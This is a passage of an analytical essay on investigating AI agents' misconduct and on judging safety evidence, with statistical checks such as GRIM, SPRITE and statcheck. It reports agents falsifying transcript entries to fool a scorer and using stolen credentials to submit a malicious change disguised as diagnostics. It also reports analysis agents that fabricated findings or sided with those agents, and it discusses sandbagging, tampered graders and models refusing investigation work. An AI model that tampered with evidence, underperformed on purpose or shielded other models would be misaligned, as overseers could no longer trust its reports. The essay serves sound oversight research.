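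The investigators learned of the falsified entries only on their third visit. On the first, they looked for deception in 10 to 30 transcripts, which might easily have included no falsified ones. On the second, they searched all of the roughly 285 transcripts they had by then. If the 7% rate held in that set, about 20 of them contained falsified entries. But they were searching for attempts to deceive people and evade security checks, and neither description fits an agent preparing to fool a scorer very well. They discovered the scale of the tampering only after they followed up an earlier result and wrote a search specifically for transcript tampering.

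Sloan, in *Digital pantograph*, objects to delegated reading for roughly this reason. A model that reads documents for someone answers that person's questions, but a person who reads them also thinks of new ones. The draft that the investigators sent to OpenAI after the second visit was already long, and a reader could not have told from it that this question was missing.

### Errors, sympathy and possible deception

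Wijk and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this method, most plainly that the analysis agents made mistakes that nobody caught at first. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and the investigators did not realize this for some time. Another fabricated several differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the known ones.

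Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository and had labelled it as harmless diagnostics. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, which the investigators had review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had approval from the board, meaning the agents' own message board. Albergotti compares this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

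Neither analysis agent said anything plainly false, so a reviewer checking their summaries fact by fact might have approved both. Anthropic's monitor made a similar mistake when it accepted Claude Mythos 5's belief that it was in a simulation. The investigators also worried that an analyst might err in the opposite direction, by adopting an agent's view of itself and exaggerating how clever and well organized the agents were.

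The remaining weakness is that an analysis agent might have misled them on purpose. They never noticed Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have. They had more reason than usual to worry because Sol was running about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. They also thought that reading transcripts full of agents cooperating might make Sol more inclined to side with those agents.

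As with Claude's review of the August risk report, it is easier to check what Sol found than whether it missed anything. For example, the investigators report that agents very rarely reasoned about hiding from people. This finding rests largely on Sol's search of the transcripts, which turned up few instances. A careless, overly sympathetic or deceptive analyst would have returned much the same result. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that their own ongoing monitoring for severe deception had so far found nothing notable. Safety cases often need negative findings like these, so a bad analyst would pose a greater risk to a safety case than to an incident report.

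### Checking the analysis against known facts

The investigators did have some good checks. In one, they picked 100 of the agents' messages to each other at random and asked an analysis agent to look for where each had been written in the transcripts. The messages and transcripts were separate records, so a message with no matching transcript suggested that a transcript was missing.

On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the analysis agent found the source of only 3. OpenAI searched more carefully and found 6, then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by looking for signs of the break-in. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much fuller set, selected with a simple search for agents that had used the message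 board. When they repeated the test on a fresh sample, the analysis agent found the exact action behind 93 messages and the probable source of 6 more, and found no source for one.

The investigators concluded from this that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board. "Well over" is slightly generous, because one miss in 100 could fairly easily occur if the true figure were only about 96%, but the dataset is clearly better than the earlier one. Sol did this work too, but its involvement mattered less here because each match came with a location that a person could look up. The check could detect only missing transcripts, so a transcript with falsified entries would have passed.

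The investigators also had to estimate when events happened, since the transcripts gave only approximate start and end times. They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance by checking its computer's clock, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times and compared them with the estimates. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the real time and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to come in clusters, so the test mostly covered periods when another known time was close by, which are easier to estimate.

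OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions from its own records. The investigators thought they already knew the times of ten of them, and they were right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between those moments, and the investigators' estimates were right to within a few minutes. Twenty cases are too few to reveal rare large errors, and the investigators accept that some of their times may be wrong by hours. In one case, an agent seemed to have falsified an entry before the message board existed. They think the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the entry wasn't a real falsification.

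### Whether an implicated model should investigate

One objection is that the method would fail if the models were colluding, which is when an investigation would matter most. Sloan imagines a model that is asked to search related models' transcripts for misconduct and replies that it has read all 1.2 million messages and found nothing. Tracing messages wouldn't expose it, since it could trace every message correctly and still leave out the worst conduct. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to think that the analysis agents would sabotage this investigation, but he listed this as one reason the case was easier than future ones may be.

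Wijk and colleagues reply that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time they had. Given the amount of text, that is clearly right, but it is a better defence of using AI than of using Sol. It also depends on the time and staff available. A larger team with several months could not have read everything either, but it could have read much more and followed up the searches that these three people hardly had time to look at. The developer partly controls how much time and access outside investigators get.

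Wijk and colleagues don't discuss using another company's model instead. Confidentiality would be one obstacle, and cybersecurity filters would be another. Sol's filters got in the way at first, and OpenAI had to provide access without them. *How good are slop-vestigators?*, a follow-up from September 2026, ran into the same problem with Anthropic's models. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every request to investigate a similar incident, and Claude Opus 5 handed over to an older model partway through every two-hour attempt.

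That follow-up tested twelve models on records of a different message board, which OpenAI agents had set up on a German wiki. Each model wrote a report, and its score depended mostly on how many of 38 findings from a human investigation the report included. Opus 5, with help from the older model, came first with 51.5%, and Sol scored 48.6% when it had two hours. People who direct many agents and question their results should do better than a single unassisted run. But the models in the test received a fixed set of records, whereas Wijk and colleagues first had to discover that their records were incomplete.

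The testers also checked whether models favoured their own company. OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company. This was still true when the testers changed the names in the records to make the agents look like Anthropic's, which suggests general caution more than an effort to protect OpenAI. Sol did somewhat better on these findings in the Anthropic version (24% against 15%), but the testers found no statistically significant bias towards a model's own company. They put the chance of a cover-up at about 5%. The test had so few runs that it could easily have missed a modest bias. Even without bias, a model that is cautious about naming a company can leave investigators without the explanation they need.

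OpenAI plans to rely more on AI models that monitor other models' reasoning, and Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) argues that Greenblatt's experience calls this into question. It does to some extent, but monitoring is easier than investigating. A monitor only has to flag one agent, without reconstructing what 1,200 of them did together, and many of these agents wrote openly that they were breaking the rules. OpenAI maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident. A monitor that shared Sol's sympathy for the agents could still play down what it saw, and somebody would still have to investigate whatever it flagged. Greenblatt thinks investigating is getting harder because AI agents' ability to pursue large, unwanted projects is growing faster than AI's ability to help people understand them.

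## How a compromised source weakens a safety argument

Doubt about a source, such as Sol in the Hugging Face investigation, limits how much its evidence can prove but doesn't make that evidence worthless. We can estimate the limit roughly with elementary probability.

### One test from a doubtful source

Suppose that Tarn 3 is either safe or unsafe, with nothing in between. A safe model passes a certain test with probability p, and an unsafe one passes with probability q. The likelihood ratio of a pass, p/q, is how many times more probable a pass is if the model is safe than if it is unsafe. With p = 0.95 and q = 0.05, the ratio is 19. Someone who began with even odds that Tarn 3 is safe should be 95% confident that it is safe after it passes.

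Now let f be the chance that an unsafe Tarn 3's influence makes the evidence read as a pass regardless. It might recognize the test and behave well for the occasion, edit a transcript, or explain itself in a way that sways the grader. An unsafe model then has two routes to a pass. With probability f it compromises the evidence and passes for certain. With probability 1 − f the evidence is honest, and it passes with probability q. The two routes together have probability f + (1 − f)q, so the likelihood ratio becomes:

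p / (f + (1 − f)q)

If f is 0.1, the denominator is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and the ratio drops from 19 to about 6.6. Starting from even odds, the evidence now raises confidence to 87% instead of 95%.

The denominator can never be smaller than f, so the ratio can never exceed p/f, which is 9.5 here. Even if the developer improved the test until an honest run caught every unsafe model, the ratio would rise only from 6.6 to 9.5.

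### More tests from the same source

Likelihood ratios multiply when tests are independent, so three genuine passes give a combined ratio of 19 × 19 × 19 = 6,859. Starting from even odds, the chance that Tarn 3 is unsafe is then about 1 in 6,900.

But suppose that Tarn 2 builds and grades all three tests, and that an unsafe Tarn 3 that can fool Tarn 2 once can fool it every time. The tests then share one influence, and their combined ratio is p³ / (f + (1 − f)q³), or about 8.6, which is less than half the ratio for one uncompromised test. The chance that Tarn 3 is unsafe is still about 1 in 10.

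The third test slightly weakens the evidence for safety, since two passes give 8.8. An unsafe model that has already passed twice has almost certainly compromised the evidence, so it has a 98% chance of passing again. A safe model has only a 95% chance, because it sometimes fails through bad luck. With these numbers, 45 passes in a row would be slightly more likely from an unsafe model than from a safe one. For the same reason, some forensic tests look for results that are too uniform to be real.

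A second source helps much more than a second test from the same source, even if it is no more reliable than the first. Two separate sources, each with f = 0.1, give about 6.6 × 6.6 = 43, compared with 8.8 for two tests from one source. This holds only if their errors are independent, and models from different companies still make some of the same mistakes.

### Testing the evidence instead

The developer could also examine the evidence instead of testing Tarn 3 again. Suppose a fairly poor forensic test catches half of all compromised evidence and wrongly flags 5% of honest evidence. If the developer runs it once on the three results and it flags nothing, the ratio nearly doubles, from 8.6 to about 16, whereas a third test of the model added nothing.

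If the forensic test raises a flag, the ratio falls to about 0.86, and the three passes no longer favour safety. The developer has to be willing to accept that outcome, because a report of "no problems found" carries little information if the developer would have explained away any flag.

A second forensic test would raise the ratio to about 31 if it caught half of the compromised evidence that the first one missed. If both tests miss the same forgeries, the second adds nothing, for the same reason that the third test of Tarn 3 added nothing.

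The likelihood ratios for several values of f are as follows.

| Chance that an unsafe model compromises the evidence (f) | One pass | Three passes, one source | Three passes and a clean forensic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 6,859 | 6,859 |
| 1% | 16 | 85 | 159 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 8.6 | 16 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 2.9 | 5.4 |

### Which assumptions matter

The formula assumes that only an unsafe model compromises the evidence, but a bug that turned every result into a pass would affect safe models' results too. A 10% chance of such a bug gives a ratio of 8.7 for three tests, almost the same as before, so the developer can't dismiss the problem by showing that its models wouldn't deliberately corrupt the evidence.

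The formula also treats compromise as all or nothing. A grader that is only biased towards passing models does less damage over a long series of tests than a fully compromised one, because each new test still has some chance of catching an unsafe model.

The value of q and the independence of the honest tests are harder to defend. To know that an unsafe model would fail 95% of the time, a developer needs unsafe models to try the test on. It can train some deliberately, but they may not resemble one that arises by accident. Three tests from one team may also all miss the same behaviour, even without tampering. But the pessimistic result hardly depends on independence. If the three tests were exact duplicates, the 6,859 would fall to 19, while the 8.6 would only fall to 6.6.

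That leaves f, which is the hardest number to defend and matters most.

### Why past data can't supply f

To measure f directly, someone would have to count the unsafe models that compromised their evidence, but each of these cases looks like an ordinary pass in the records.

In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, a report on how far to trust a safety case, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) retell a wartime example of misleading evidence. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald saw that the data covered only planes that had survived. Planes hit badly in the engine had not come back, so the engine needed the armour.

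Known cases of falsified evidence include only those that someone detected. The 7% rate that Wijk and colleagues reported therefore doesn't show how often a more careful model would avoid detection, and the next model will probably be more capable than any in the record. A developer can instruct a model to cheat on its own evaluation and measure how often it succeeds. This test is useful, but it measures how well the model cheats when told to, and an unsafe model acting for its own reasons might try harder or less often.

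Aircraft engineers also have to reason about faults they haven't seen, and Bloomfield and Rushby describe a way to do it. If c is the confidence that an aircraft has no dangerous faults, and x is the chance that a faulty one fails on a given flight, then the chance of n flights without a failure is c + (1 − c)(1 − x)ⁿ. This probability never drops below c, however large n becomes. Like f, c is a fixed term that further trials can't reduce, but c works in favour of safety. The engineers don't need to know x either, because they can assume the worst case and still draw useful conclusions from a record of safe flights. But the method relies on people noticing failures. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas a successfully doctored transcript is filed with the others, so a year without known incidents is much weaker evidence about f.

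### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

Defeaters are safety engineers' standard way to record such doubts in a safety case. A defeater is a stated reason why a piece of evidence might not support its claim, or why the claim might be false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters into three types. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a log in which Tarn 3 disables the monitor. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, such as the fact that the transcripts were cut off. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence, even if the evidence itself is accepted, such as the fact that the 40 tasks Tarn 3 passed were impossible to fail.

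*Assurance 2.0* (2020), by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, proposes a method centered on the search for defeaters, partly to counter developers' tendency to look only for evidence that they are right. Under this method, an unresolved defeater leaves its claim unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it, up to the top of the case. The developer must refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or explicitly accept the remaining risk as small.

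This rule is strict, but a softer one can hide the problem. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that gives the number of resolved defeaters out of the total. A score of 19 out of 20 looks good even if the one unresolved defeater is that Tarn 2 graded everything. A developer can also resolve a defeater just by declaring it implausible. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore proposes standard records of defeaters that include a written rationale reviewers can audit, especially when someone dismisses a defeater.

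Assurance 2.0 also uses confirmation measures, which express how strongly evidence supports a claim. Final confidence is a poor guide to that strength because it also depends on prior confidence. A developer that was 95% sure of its model beforehand will be over 97% sure after a result with a likelihood ratio of only 2. One measure, named after the economist John Maynard Keynes, therefore compares confidence before and after the evidence. Another, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Scores for independent evidence can be added on this scale, so three honest passes at 1.28 each (in base 10) total 3.84, while the three passes under a shared influence total 0.93.

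Bloomfield and Rushby give the same advice for a more general reason. Once a system has passed some tests, further passes are expected, so they add little evidence. An assessor should look for a result that would still be surprising if the claim were false, which usually requires a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code.

### An outside review of a DeepMind safety case

In April 2026 an outside team published a review that applied Assurance 2.0 to a Google DeepMind safety case. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. Its evidence of safety was that Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored poorly on tests of each.

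In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) considered whether each body of evidence was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. A likelihood ratio would express this as a number, but they chose not to publish any because they thought the probabilities were too subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right things. They gave their verdicts in words instead. They judged that the scores moderately confirmed that the model could not do these particular tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use.

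The reviewers also found that the tests provided much less evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. With the values of p and q used above, eleven independent results would give a likelihood ratio of over 100 trillion, while three would give 6,859. Only two of the five stealth tests offered meaningful support.

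All of that would hold even if the model had tried its best. DeepMind had listed sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, as a possible problem. The reviewers call it an undercutting defeater and object that the safety case still treats the results as reliable. A sandbagging model would presumably do badly on both the stealth tests and the awareness tests, so sandbagging could distort the evidence across the whole case. The reviewers add that DeepMind did not consider whether someone, or the model, could attack the evaluation software. If AI systems help to write the monitors, graders and logs that later oversee AI systems, the oversight is no longer an independent safeguard.

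The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, though they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one. The two who weighed the evidence valued the exercise because it made them look at the tests from several angles, but they said its outputs were "not directly useful".

### Whether the numbers are false precision

Many safety engineers would approve of leaving the numbers out. In 2025 Barrett and colleagues cited interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical confidence and one had a positive view. When they tried to quantify confidence themselves, they found that being 95% confident in one small fragment of a safety case required about 99.3% confidence in each of its seven parts, which they doubted anyone could achieve.

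A more serious objection is that the calculations can give absurd answers. Graydon and Holloway examined 12 methods and found that all of them could. In one of their examples, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, yet confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. A reader who saw only the final figure could not tell that a crucial part of the argument had failed.

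Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, reply that nobody should calculate anything until the argument has passed a check of its logic, which that example would have failed. They also point out that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, American officials interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. But they accept that before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on unjustified risk figures while engineers had serious worries they had not quantified.

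The new method handles shared influence better than the old one. Suppose testing leaves 5% doubt about a claim and code analysis leaves 10%. If the two fail independently, the combined doubt is 0.5%, but if they fail together, it is still 5%. Independence is itself a claim that needs support, and if confidence in it is only 90%, overall confidence is 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which seems too harsh, but it stops a developer from assuming independence without support.

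The same report includes an example about an unreliable grader, which software engineers call a test oracle. In this example, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time, but only 13% of the time if the developer first requires a specification clear enough to test against. Bloomfield and Rushby say they plucked the inputs "from the air" and care more about the relationships between the quantities than about their values. Either the inputs or the 33% must be wrong, because the printed inputs never give an incorrect program more than a 30% chance of passing. The advice to improve the grader before running more tests still holds.

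The values of p, q and f in the Tarn example are invented too, and a safety case that reported a ratio of 8.6 would deserve the criticism. The bound p/f is much easier to defend because it doesn't depend on q or on the number of tests. Since p can't exceed 1, a developer that wants a ratio of 100 from a single source has to argue that f is no more than 1%. The value of f is still a guess, but if one reviewer puts it at 5% and another at 15%, the bound is 19 for the first and about 6 for the second, and neither should accept a safety case that treats three passes from Tarn 2 as three independent results.

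## Checking whether reported numbers are possible

Someone who has only the published report can still check some of its numbers, because certain figures can't come from any real set of results. If 28 people answer a yes-or-no question, the share who say yes can be 50.0% (14 people) or 53.6% (15 people), but it can't be 52.0%, because no whole number of people out of 28 gives that percentage.

### The GRIM test

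In *The GRIM test*, Brown and Heathers (2016) turned this observation into a check on averages. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", and it works on any average of whole numbers. The reader multiplies the reported average by the number of people, rounds to the nearest whole number, divides by the number of people, and rounds to the number of decimals in the report. If the result differs from the reported average, that average is impossible.

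In their invented example, 28 people rate how strongly they believe that pigs can fly, using whole numbers from 1 to 7, and the report gives an average of 5.19. That average would require the ratings to add up to 145.32, but whole numbers always have a whole-number total. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18 and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so no set of answers gives 5.19.

A percentage is also an average of whole numbers, with 1 for each run that counts and 0 for each that doesn't. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A reported figure of 14.2% would have been impossible, because 67 runs give 14.1% and 68 give 14.3%. A reader could have spotted that error without seeing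 any transcripts.

茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, also gives counts for GPT-5.6 Sol (60) and GPT-5.5 (54), which match the reported 12.6% and 11.4%. For two Claude models, the article gives only percentages, 9.1% and 7.8%. These fit 43 and 37 runs if each model also had 475 runs. This is weaker support, because two made-up percentages would both match a whole number of runs out of 475 about 23% of the time.

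These checks don't test whether the models tried to cheat in those runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that an AI monitor labelled the runs and may have missed some cases, so the rates are lower bounds.

### When the test has power

An evaluation of 475 runs can produce only 476 of the 1,001 percentages with one decimal place from 0.0% to 100.0%, so a percentage chosen at random from these has about a 52% chance of being impossible. In general, an average of N whole numbers, reported to D decimal places, can be impossible only if N is less than 10 to the power D. A percentage with one decimal place is a fraction with three, so the test cannot catch errors with 1,000 runs or more.

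| Number of runs | Impossible whole-number percentages | Impossible with one decimal | Impossible with two decimals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 59% | 96% | over 99% |
| 100 | none | 90% | 99% |
| 475 | none | 52% | 95% |
| 1,000 | none | none | 90% |
| 10,000 | none | none | none |

GRIM is therefore most useful for small evaluations, for subgroups within large ones, and for reports that give an extra decimal place. Anthropic reported its corrected BrowseComp score for Opus 4.6 to two decimal places. The benchmark has 1,266 questions, so about 87% of two-decimal percentages would fail the test. Both the original score of 83.97% (1,063 correct answers) and the corrected score of 83.73% (1,060) pass, and they differ by the three answers that Anthropic marked wrong.

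Reporting the failure rate to one more decimal place could also have exposed the 20 runs that Tarn 2 dropped from its report on Tarn 3. To two decimals, 4 failures in 980 runs is 0.41%, which is impossible for the 1,000 runs in the report because 1,000 runs can only give multiples of 0.1%. If Tarn 2 had copied 0.41% from the analysis, a reader could have known that the stated number of runs was wrong. But if Tarn 2 had recalculated the rate from 1,000 runs, it would have printed 0.40%, and the test would not have detected the dropped runs.

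At 475 runs, GRIM catches about half of the percentages that someone invents without first choosing a whole number of runs. Such percentages are a small part of what can go wrong, so GRIM is less useful than the fairly poor forensic test in the earlier calculation, which caught half of all compromised evidence.

### What GRIM found in psychology

Brown and Heathers examined 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals. They could check only 71, because the rest had samples that were too large or reported no suitable data. Of the 71 articles, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible number, and 16 had substantial problems.

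Brown and Heathers then asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles. They received data or technical details for nine and confirmed reporting errors in all nine. Many of the errors had innocent causes. One team's spreadsheet formula had selected the wrong cells, and another team had excluded several participants from its analysis but still counted them in its sample. Brown and Heathers doubted that they would ever see the data for eight of the other articles, so the nine may not be typical of the rest.

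A number can also fail the test because the reader made a mistake. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over experiments on whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic found several averages that seemed impossible, but the researchers replied that each person's score combined two or three ratings. The correct divisor was therefore two or three times the number of people, which made some of the averages possible. The commentary recommends reporting a failure conditionally, as impossible *if* the scores are whole numbers and the sample size is right. That seems sensible for AI evaluations too, since their scoring rules are often more complicated than a questionnaire's.

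### Standard deviations and reconstructed data

Reports often give a standard deviation as well as an average, to show how widely the results vary. *The GRIMMER test* (Anaya, 2016) extended GRIM to standard deviations. GRIMMER first runs GRIM on the average. It then checks whether whole numbers could produce the reported variance (the square of the standard deviation) in a sample of that size, and finally whether that variance and average can occur together.

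Suppose five whole numbers are reported to have an average of 1.0 and a variance of 0.2. The average passes GRIM, and five whole numbers can have a variance that rounds to 0.2. But the numbers must total 5, and for this variance their squares must total 6. A whole number and its square are either both odd or both even, so the same is true of the two totals. Since 5 is odd and 6 is even, the reported combination is impossible.

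GRIMMER works best when the sample and the standard deviation are small. It adds little for pass-or-fail results, because their standard deviation follows from the pass rate. It is more useful for ratings, such as a grader's scores from 0 to 10.

Heathers, Anaya and colleagues, in *Recovering data from summary statistics*, go further and reconstruct possible data. Their method, SPRITE, needs the average, standard deviation, sample size, and lowest and highest possible values. It starts with random values that have the right average, then repeatedly raises one value and lowers another to move the standard deviation towards the reported one without changing the average. When the standard deviations match, the program has found one data set that could have produced the summary, and it can start again to find others.

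They tried SPRITE on a study of school lunches by the food researcher Brian Wansink and colleagues, in which 45 children took an average of 19.4 carrots each, with a standard deviation of 19.9. SPRITE could match these figures only if at least one child took 41 or more carrots, and with a maximum of 41, nearly every child had to take either none or 41. According to a later correction, these were matchstick carrots, each a quarter of a carrot, which made the numbers much more plausible. The journal eventually retracted the paper, and its stated reason was a problem with how the paper credited its funding.

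SPRITE could reveal worrying scores behind a reassuring average in a safety evaluation. Suppose a grader scores 50 of Tarn 3's transcripts from 0 (no concern) to 10 (extreme concern), and the report gives an average of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 1.88. If the report uses the usual formula for a sample, only one set of whole-number scores fits: 47 zeros, a 1, a 9 and a 10. A reader could then ask what happened in the transcripts that scored 9 and 10.

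Most summary statistics fit many data sets, and SPRITE may not find them all, so a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. A newer method, CLOSURE, finds every matching data set but can take too long on large problems (ecosyste.ms). *unsum* (Jung, 2025) is free software for CLOSURE.

### Recalculating p-values

Many papers also report a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The program statcheck tests whether reported p-values agree with the figures printed beside them. It converts an article to plain text, searches for results in the standard format of the American Psychological Association (APA), recalculates each p-value, and flags any mismatch that rounding can't explain. If the recalculated p-value changes whether the result is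 significant, statcheck labels the mismatch gross.

Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, ran statcheck on 30,717 articles and found results it could read in 16,695 of them. Of those, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value, and 12.9% had at least one grossly inconsistent one. Among individual p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% grossly so. Gross errors were more common in results reported as significant (1.56%) than in the others (0.97%). Researchers may have deliberately misreported those numbers in their favor, or they may not have rechecked results they liked.

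In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Böschen (2024) argues that nobody should use the program to detect errors. He ran it on 187 short test results and found that small departures from APA style, such as a semicolon in place of a comma, made it skip a result. It also misclassified other statistics as chi-squared tests, which can produce false alarms. He cites an earlier critique by Schmidt that put the program's sensitivity at 0.52, meaning it caught only about half of the errors.

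Böschen wrote his test cases himself, so they don't show how often such formats appear in journals. But Nuijten and colleagues' own validation supports part of his complaint. In 49 articles that people had checked by hand, statcheck extracted only 67.5% of the results. It flagged 7.2% of those as inconsistent, whereas the human checkers had flagged 4.3%. The difference arose mostly because statcheck treated "p = .000" as an error and didn't account for corrections for multiple tests. So a clean result from statcheck is weak evidence that a paper has no errors, but a flag is more useful because anyone can redo the flagged calculation.

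AI safety reports rarely use APA format, so the program would be of little help with them, but the same recalculation is easy to do by hand. If we treat AISI's counts of 67 and 54 cheating runs as coming from independent samples of 475 runs each, the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 has a p-value of about 0.21. A report that called this difference significant would need to include a justification.

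### Machine-learning papers and AI reviewers

Machine-learning papers usually report several scores from the same test, and these constrain one another. In an example from *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023), a program has to find the 100 positive cases among 1,100, which could be 100 runs with cheating and 1,000 honest ones. Its sensitivity is 0.81, so it found 81 of the 100. Its F1 score, which also takes false alarms into account, is 0.4894, which is possible only if it raised 150 false alarms. Its accuracy must then be 931 out of 1,100, or 0.8464, and a paper that reported 0.8474 would be wrong. This check suits AI graders and monitors well because developers describe them with the same scores.

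Kovács and Fazekas applied their methods to more than 100 papers on finding blood vessels in images of the retina. They identified a flaw in how researchers handled the circular edge of the images, which biased the rankings in almost all the papers. They also found highly cited studies of skin lesions whose scores could not have come from the experiments described. In research on premature birth, another team had rebuilt 11 published methods to show that the reported results were too optimistic, but Kovács and Fazekas could detect the underlying mistake from the scores alone.

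There is little public evidence that AI developers run such checks on their own safety reports. The guide *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) does cite both GRIM and mlscorecheck. In *Using AI-Powered Data Extraction to Improve Reproducibility in Scientific Literature*, Pleunes (2025) investigated whether AI could extract numbers for statcheck and GRIM from a wider range of papers. Böschen thinks language models could help with unusual formats but could not replace a knowledgeable reader. Extracting the numbers is a fairly safe job for an AI reviewer because an ordinary program can do the arithmetic, though the reviewer could still skip a table.

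*PRISMM-Bench* (2025) tests AI models on 384 real inconsistencies from 353 papers at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. The paper itself has a small inconsistency. It reports that 29 papers, or 7.6%, contain more than one inconsistency, but 29 out of 353 is 8.2%. The 7.6% is 29 out of 384, so somebody apparently divided by the number of inconsistencies instead of the number of papers. GRIM would have missed this because 27 out of 353 rounds to 7.6%, so a reader can catch the error only because the paper also prints the count of 29.

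### What evaluation reports need to disclose

Publishing counts is the most useful step, since readers can then simply divide. For the other checks to work, a report also needs to explain how it got from individual runs to the printed figure. It should include:

- the number of runs behind each percentage, and how many of them passed or failed;
- how many runs the developer launched, excluded and repeated, and why;
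- the rounding rule, with final zeros kept, because 3.40 is a more precise claim than 3.4;
- any weighting or partial credit;
- the number of tasks, the number of repeats for each, and whether the average is over runs or over tasks;
- the formula for any standard deviation or error bar, and the range of possible scores.

Averaging over tasks can easily make a valid number look impossible. If a model passes 3 of 5 runs on one task and 2 of 4 on another, the average of the two pass rates is 55.0%. No whole number of passes out of nine runs gives 55.0%, and the pass rate over all nine runs is 5 out of 9, or 55.6%. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader needs to know which one the report uses.

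### Fabricated raw data

All of these checks look for summaries that no data could produce. If an agent invents passes for 50 unfinished runs, adds them to the results file, and has a program calculate the pass rate, the rate will be correct for that file and will pass every arithmetic check. The same is true if the agent edits transcripts before grading, or if the grader is too lenient.

The checks work better against someone who types in a plausible average without any data behind it, or who changes a figure after the analysis. A language model that fills a gap in a table from memory is doing much the same thing. But an agent that can write code can generate a thousand false results and summarize them correctly in seconds, so passing an arithmetic check is little evidence that it is honest. To find such invented results, investigators have to examine the individual values, or compare many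 summaries to see whether they vary as real ones would.

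## Testing whether results vary as real ones should

An agent that invents a thousand results can easily average them correctly, but it must also decide how much they should vary. Real measurements vary by chance, and how much and in what pattern depends on how the data arose. Simonsohn (2012), in *Just post it*, argues that a forger must understand both the subject and the statistics to escape detection. For example, the forger must know which measurements tend to rise and fall together and how far an average should move from one sample to the next.

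People who invent data are particularly bad at getting the statistics right. When people imagine four coin tosses, they almost never imagine four identical results, although a fair coin produces them one time in eight. Invented data therefore often vary too little. They can also vary too much, or lack patterns that real data would have. Investigators learned this from human forgers, and language models may make different errors.

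### Mendel's peas

Gregor Mendel predicted that certain crosses between pea plants would produce two forms in a ratio of 3 to 1. In one experiment he counted 5,474 round seeds and 1,850 wrinkled ones, where the theory predicts 5,493 and 1,831. In *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?* (1936), the statistician Ronald Fisher argued that Mendel's results as a whole were too close to his predictions.

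Fisher calculated the chi-square statistic by squaring the difference between each observed count and its expected value, dividing by the expected value, and adding up the results. For the seeds this gives 19²/5,493 + 19²/1,831, or 0.26. If the theory is right and the data are genuine, the statistic should on average equal its degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can vary freely. The seeds have one degree of freedom, because for a given total the number of round seeds determines the number of wrinkled ones, and 0.26 is unremarkable. But over all of Mendel's experiments the statistic came to only 41.6 on 84 degrees of freedom. If the theory is right, genuine data would fit at least that well about 7 times in 100,000.

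Fisher also found a place where Mendel's data fitted a wrong prediction. To learn whether a plant bred true, Mendel grew ten of its offspring and looked for the recessive form. A plant that doesn't breed true will still produce ten offspring with the dominant form 5.6% of the time (0.75¹⁰), so Mendel should have misclassified some plants and counted about 222 of 600 as breeding true. He expected 200 and reported 201. Fisher suspected an assistant "who knew too well what was expected".

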